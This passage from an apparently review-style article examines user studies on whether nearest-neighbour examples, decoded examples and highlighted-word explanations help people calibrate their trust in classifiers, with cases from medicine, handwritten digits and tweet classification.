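The experiment found neighbours using the outputs of a linear classifier, and neighbours found using a neural network's latent vectors might be less helpful. A more serious limitation is that participants learned after every decision whether the classifier had been right. They recorded how much they trusted it on a "trust meter", which they adjusted strongly after this feedback. In practice, a doctor may not find out for months whether a label was correct. The control version included the same feedback, so feedback alone can't explain the advantage of the examples, but it may have taught people how to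 use them. Each person also made 216 decisions about only 125 leaves, so some leaves must have come up more than once.

### Neighbours that excuse a mistake

Nearest examples can also make errors look more acceptable. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes a test by Kenny and colleagues in which people judged a neural network's labels for handwritten digits. Some participants also saw similar training images, which the researchers found with a "twin system". *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) explains that this system passes the network's feature weights to a second program that looks up similar cases. The examples didn't change how people judged correct labels, but people who saw them rated the network's errors as "less incorrect".

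This could happen because, when the network labels an untidy 9 as a 7, the nearest training images may well be untidy 7s, which make the mistake look reasonable. The participants may have been right to find it reasonable, and rating an error as less serious doesn't mean they would follow the network's answer. But people don't need help to read a digit, so the examples could make a wrong answer look much more plausible while doing little to reveal the right one.

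Two differences may explain the leaf experiment's better result. Participants didn't know the species beforehand, so they learned something new from the examples. The explanations also always included leaves from competing species, while a list of nearest neighbours may contain only images that support the label.

### Skin lesions and decoded examples

In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021) surveyed 156 people about explanations from ABELE, which decodes artificial examples and counter-examples from a proxy latent space. The classifier was a neural network that distinguished eight kinds of skin lesion with an average accuracy of 83.8% across the classes. Most participants had a scientific background, and some had studied medicine or dermatology.

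The survey had ten questions, each with several parts. Participants first saw an unlabelled lesion with two examples of one class and two counter-examples of another, and chose between the two classes. They then saw a different lesion with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in the label from 0 to 100, before and after seeing the explanation. Finally, they rated how much the examples helped and how much they trusted them.

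People chose the right class 82.02% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Those with medical training chose it 91.26% of the time. But nobody did this task without the examples, so we can't tell from the survey how much the examples helped.

Average confidence in the classifier's labels rose from 67.69% to 77.12% after people saw the explanations. Metta and colleagues take this as support for the explanations. The sixth question gives reason for doubt, because the team deliberately used a wrong label there, with examples and counter-examples that supported it. Confidence in this label started at 53.08%, the lowest of all, so people had noticed that something was wrong. After the explanation, confidence rose by 21.95%, more than for any other label.

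Overtrust would produce this pattern. The team suggests that people reject wrong advice at first but adapt when further wrong advice agrees with it. Confidence in the wrong label also had more room to rise because it started low, and one image is too little evidence to confirm overtrust. But because confidence rose most for the wrong label, the average increase is not evidence of appropriate trust.

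Experts' confidence stayed lower after the error. It averaged 78.04% over the first five questions, 56.19% on the mislabelled sixth and 63.95% over the last four, although nobody had told them that the label was wrong. Participants as a whole showed no significant lasting drop, with averages of 68.75%, 60.03% and 66.71%. The experts' caution made sense, but the last four labels were all correct, so their lower confidence in these labels leaned towards undertrust. The study had no comparison group without the wrong label, so it can't rule out that the last four images were simply harder.

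The survey is evidence only about decoded examples, because participants didn't see a latent-space plot. The paper does contain one, which reduces the autoencoder's 256 latent numbers to two and shows melanomas near the centre, with most other lesions in a ring around them. Metta and colleagues believe such a plot could help medical experts and increase their trust in the explainer, but they didn't test this. The plot also shows the autoencoder's latent space, not the classifier's.

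### Truthful and random explanations

Faithful explanations should improve trust more than unfaithful ones, at least if people can tell the difference. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, using classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or not. One was 97% accurate, another was 76% accurate, and a third was 3% accurate because the team had trained it on reversed labels.

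Each explanation highlighted about four words. In the truthful version, these were words that had influenced the label, and in the nonsensical version they were chosen at random. To check the difference, the team deleted all but the highlighted words and ran the classifier again. The label stayed the same at least 97% of the time with the words from the truthful version and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

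Participants first labelled 15 tweets themselves. They then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, in fact the same ones, with the classifier's label visible. Each person saw only one classifier with one kind of explanation or none. The team analysed answers from 286 people, who reported their trust on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful words | Random words | No explanation |
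|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did. Truthful explanations never raised trust. Random words lowered trust in the 76% classifier, whose errors may have made people look more closely. For the best classifier, truthful explanations and random words lowered trust equally, so a misleading plot of an accurate classifier might also go unnoticed. A misplaced dot may be even harder to spot than a random word, since most people can see that "the" is an odd reason to call a tweet offensive.

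A good explanation did not make participants trust the worst classifier. This is encouraging, although a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time is easy to distrust. It is as predictable as the best one, because its label is almost always the opposite of the right one. But participants rated it as much less predictable, so their predictability ratings seem to have reflected how often they agreed with the classifier.

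The team also counted how often people abandoned a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one. This measure gave a different picture. For the best classifier, people who saw no explanation reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow its errors, while those who saw truthful words were the most likely. Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, the thesis behind the paper, shows how little evidence there is for this:

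| Explanation for the 97% classifier | People who could be misled | People who were |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful words | 14 | 4 |
| Random words | 17 | 2 |
| None | 23 | 1 |

The best classifier made at most one mistake in 15 tweets, and many participants never had a wrong prediction to follow. Papenmeier and colleagues call the difference between showing truthful words and showing no explanation significant, but a standard exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.06. Whether faithful explanations cause overtrust is worth testing again on inputs where the classifier makes far more errors.

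### Clinicians who see similar cases

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose full interface includes a latent-space map. The system sorts recordings of brain activity from intensive care into seizures and five other categories by comparing each recording's latent vector with those of stored examples, or prototypes. The similar cases it shows are therefore part of the calculation. The map reduces vectors of 1,275 numbers to two coordinates, so it can't show that calculation exactly.

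Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without the system, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the system. But the screen in this study showed only the recording, one similar prototype and a bar chart of the predicted classes, not the map. No one saw the prediction without the prototype, so the whole gain could have come from the prediction. The team had chosen recordings on which experts largely agreed, and the paper doesn't report how often participants followed wrong predictions.

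Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested the effect of a model's predictions separately from that of its explanations. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a neural network's estimate, and finally with explanations too. The explanations matched regions of the image to similar regions in training images.

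| Stage | Average error | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | |
| With the network's estimate | 15.7 days | 65.8% |
| With the estimate and explanations | 14.3 days | 69.2% |

The estimates reduced the error significantly, but adding the explanations did not significantly improve error or reliance any further. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the small gain at the end could have come from practice.

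Age estimates can be wrong by different amounts, so the team needed a different definition of appropriate reliance. Under their definition, people rely on the network appropriately if they move towards its estimate when it is closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and ignore it otherwise. Suppose the true age is 27 weeks, a sonographer first says 30 and the network estimates 26. Moving to 28 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 30 is under-reliance. If the true age is 31 and the network estimates 35, moving from 30 to 31 counts as over-reliance, even though the final answer is correct, because the network's estimate was further from the truth than the sonographer's first one.

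The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. More trust would have helped this group on average, but the explanations didn't increase it. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a change that could easily be due to chance.

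Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate. One clinician whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another, whose error grew by 4.6 days, found it interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve, but ten people are too few to rely on this.

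Reviews of medical AI suggest such detailed measurements are rare. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. The AI's correctness and clinicians' prior views of AI had the most consistent effects. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and three of those also found some over-reliance.

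### Prompting people to look for errors

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) rejects the assumption that explanations lead people to trust AI appropriately. It cites a study in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked least and trusted least. The paper recommends making people actively check the advice, for example by asking why it might be wrong.

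A latent-space plot could help people make this check by showing the nearest training images from the runner-up class beside those from the predicted class. If a classifier labels an untidy 9 as a 7, someone who sees it next to both 7s and 9s is more likely to notice the mistake than someone who sees it next to only 7s. The explanations in the leaf experiment always included competing classes, so that experiment can't show how much of their benefit came from this contrast. A direct test would show one group only neighbours from the predicted class and another group neighbours from both classes, give neither group feedback, and count how many wrong labels each group accepts.
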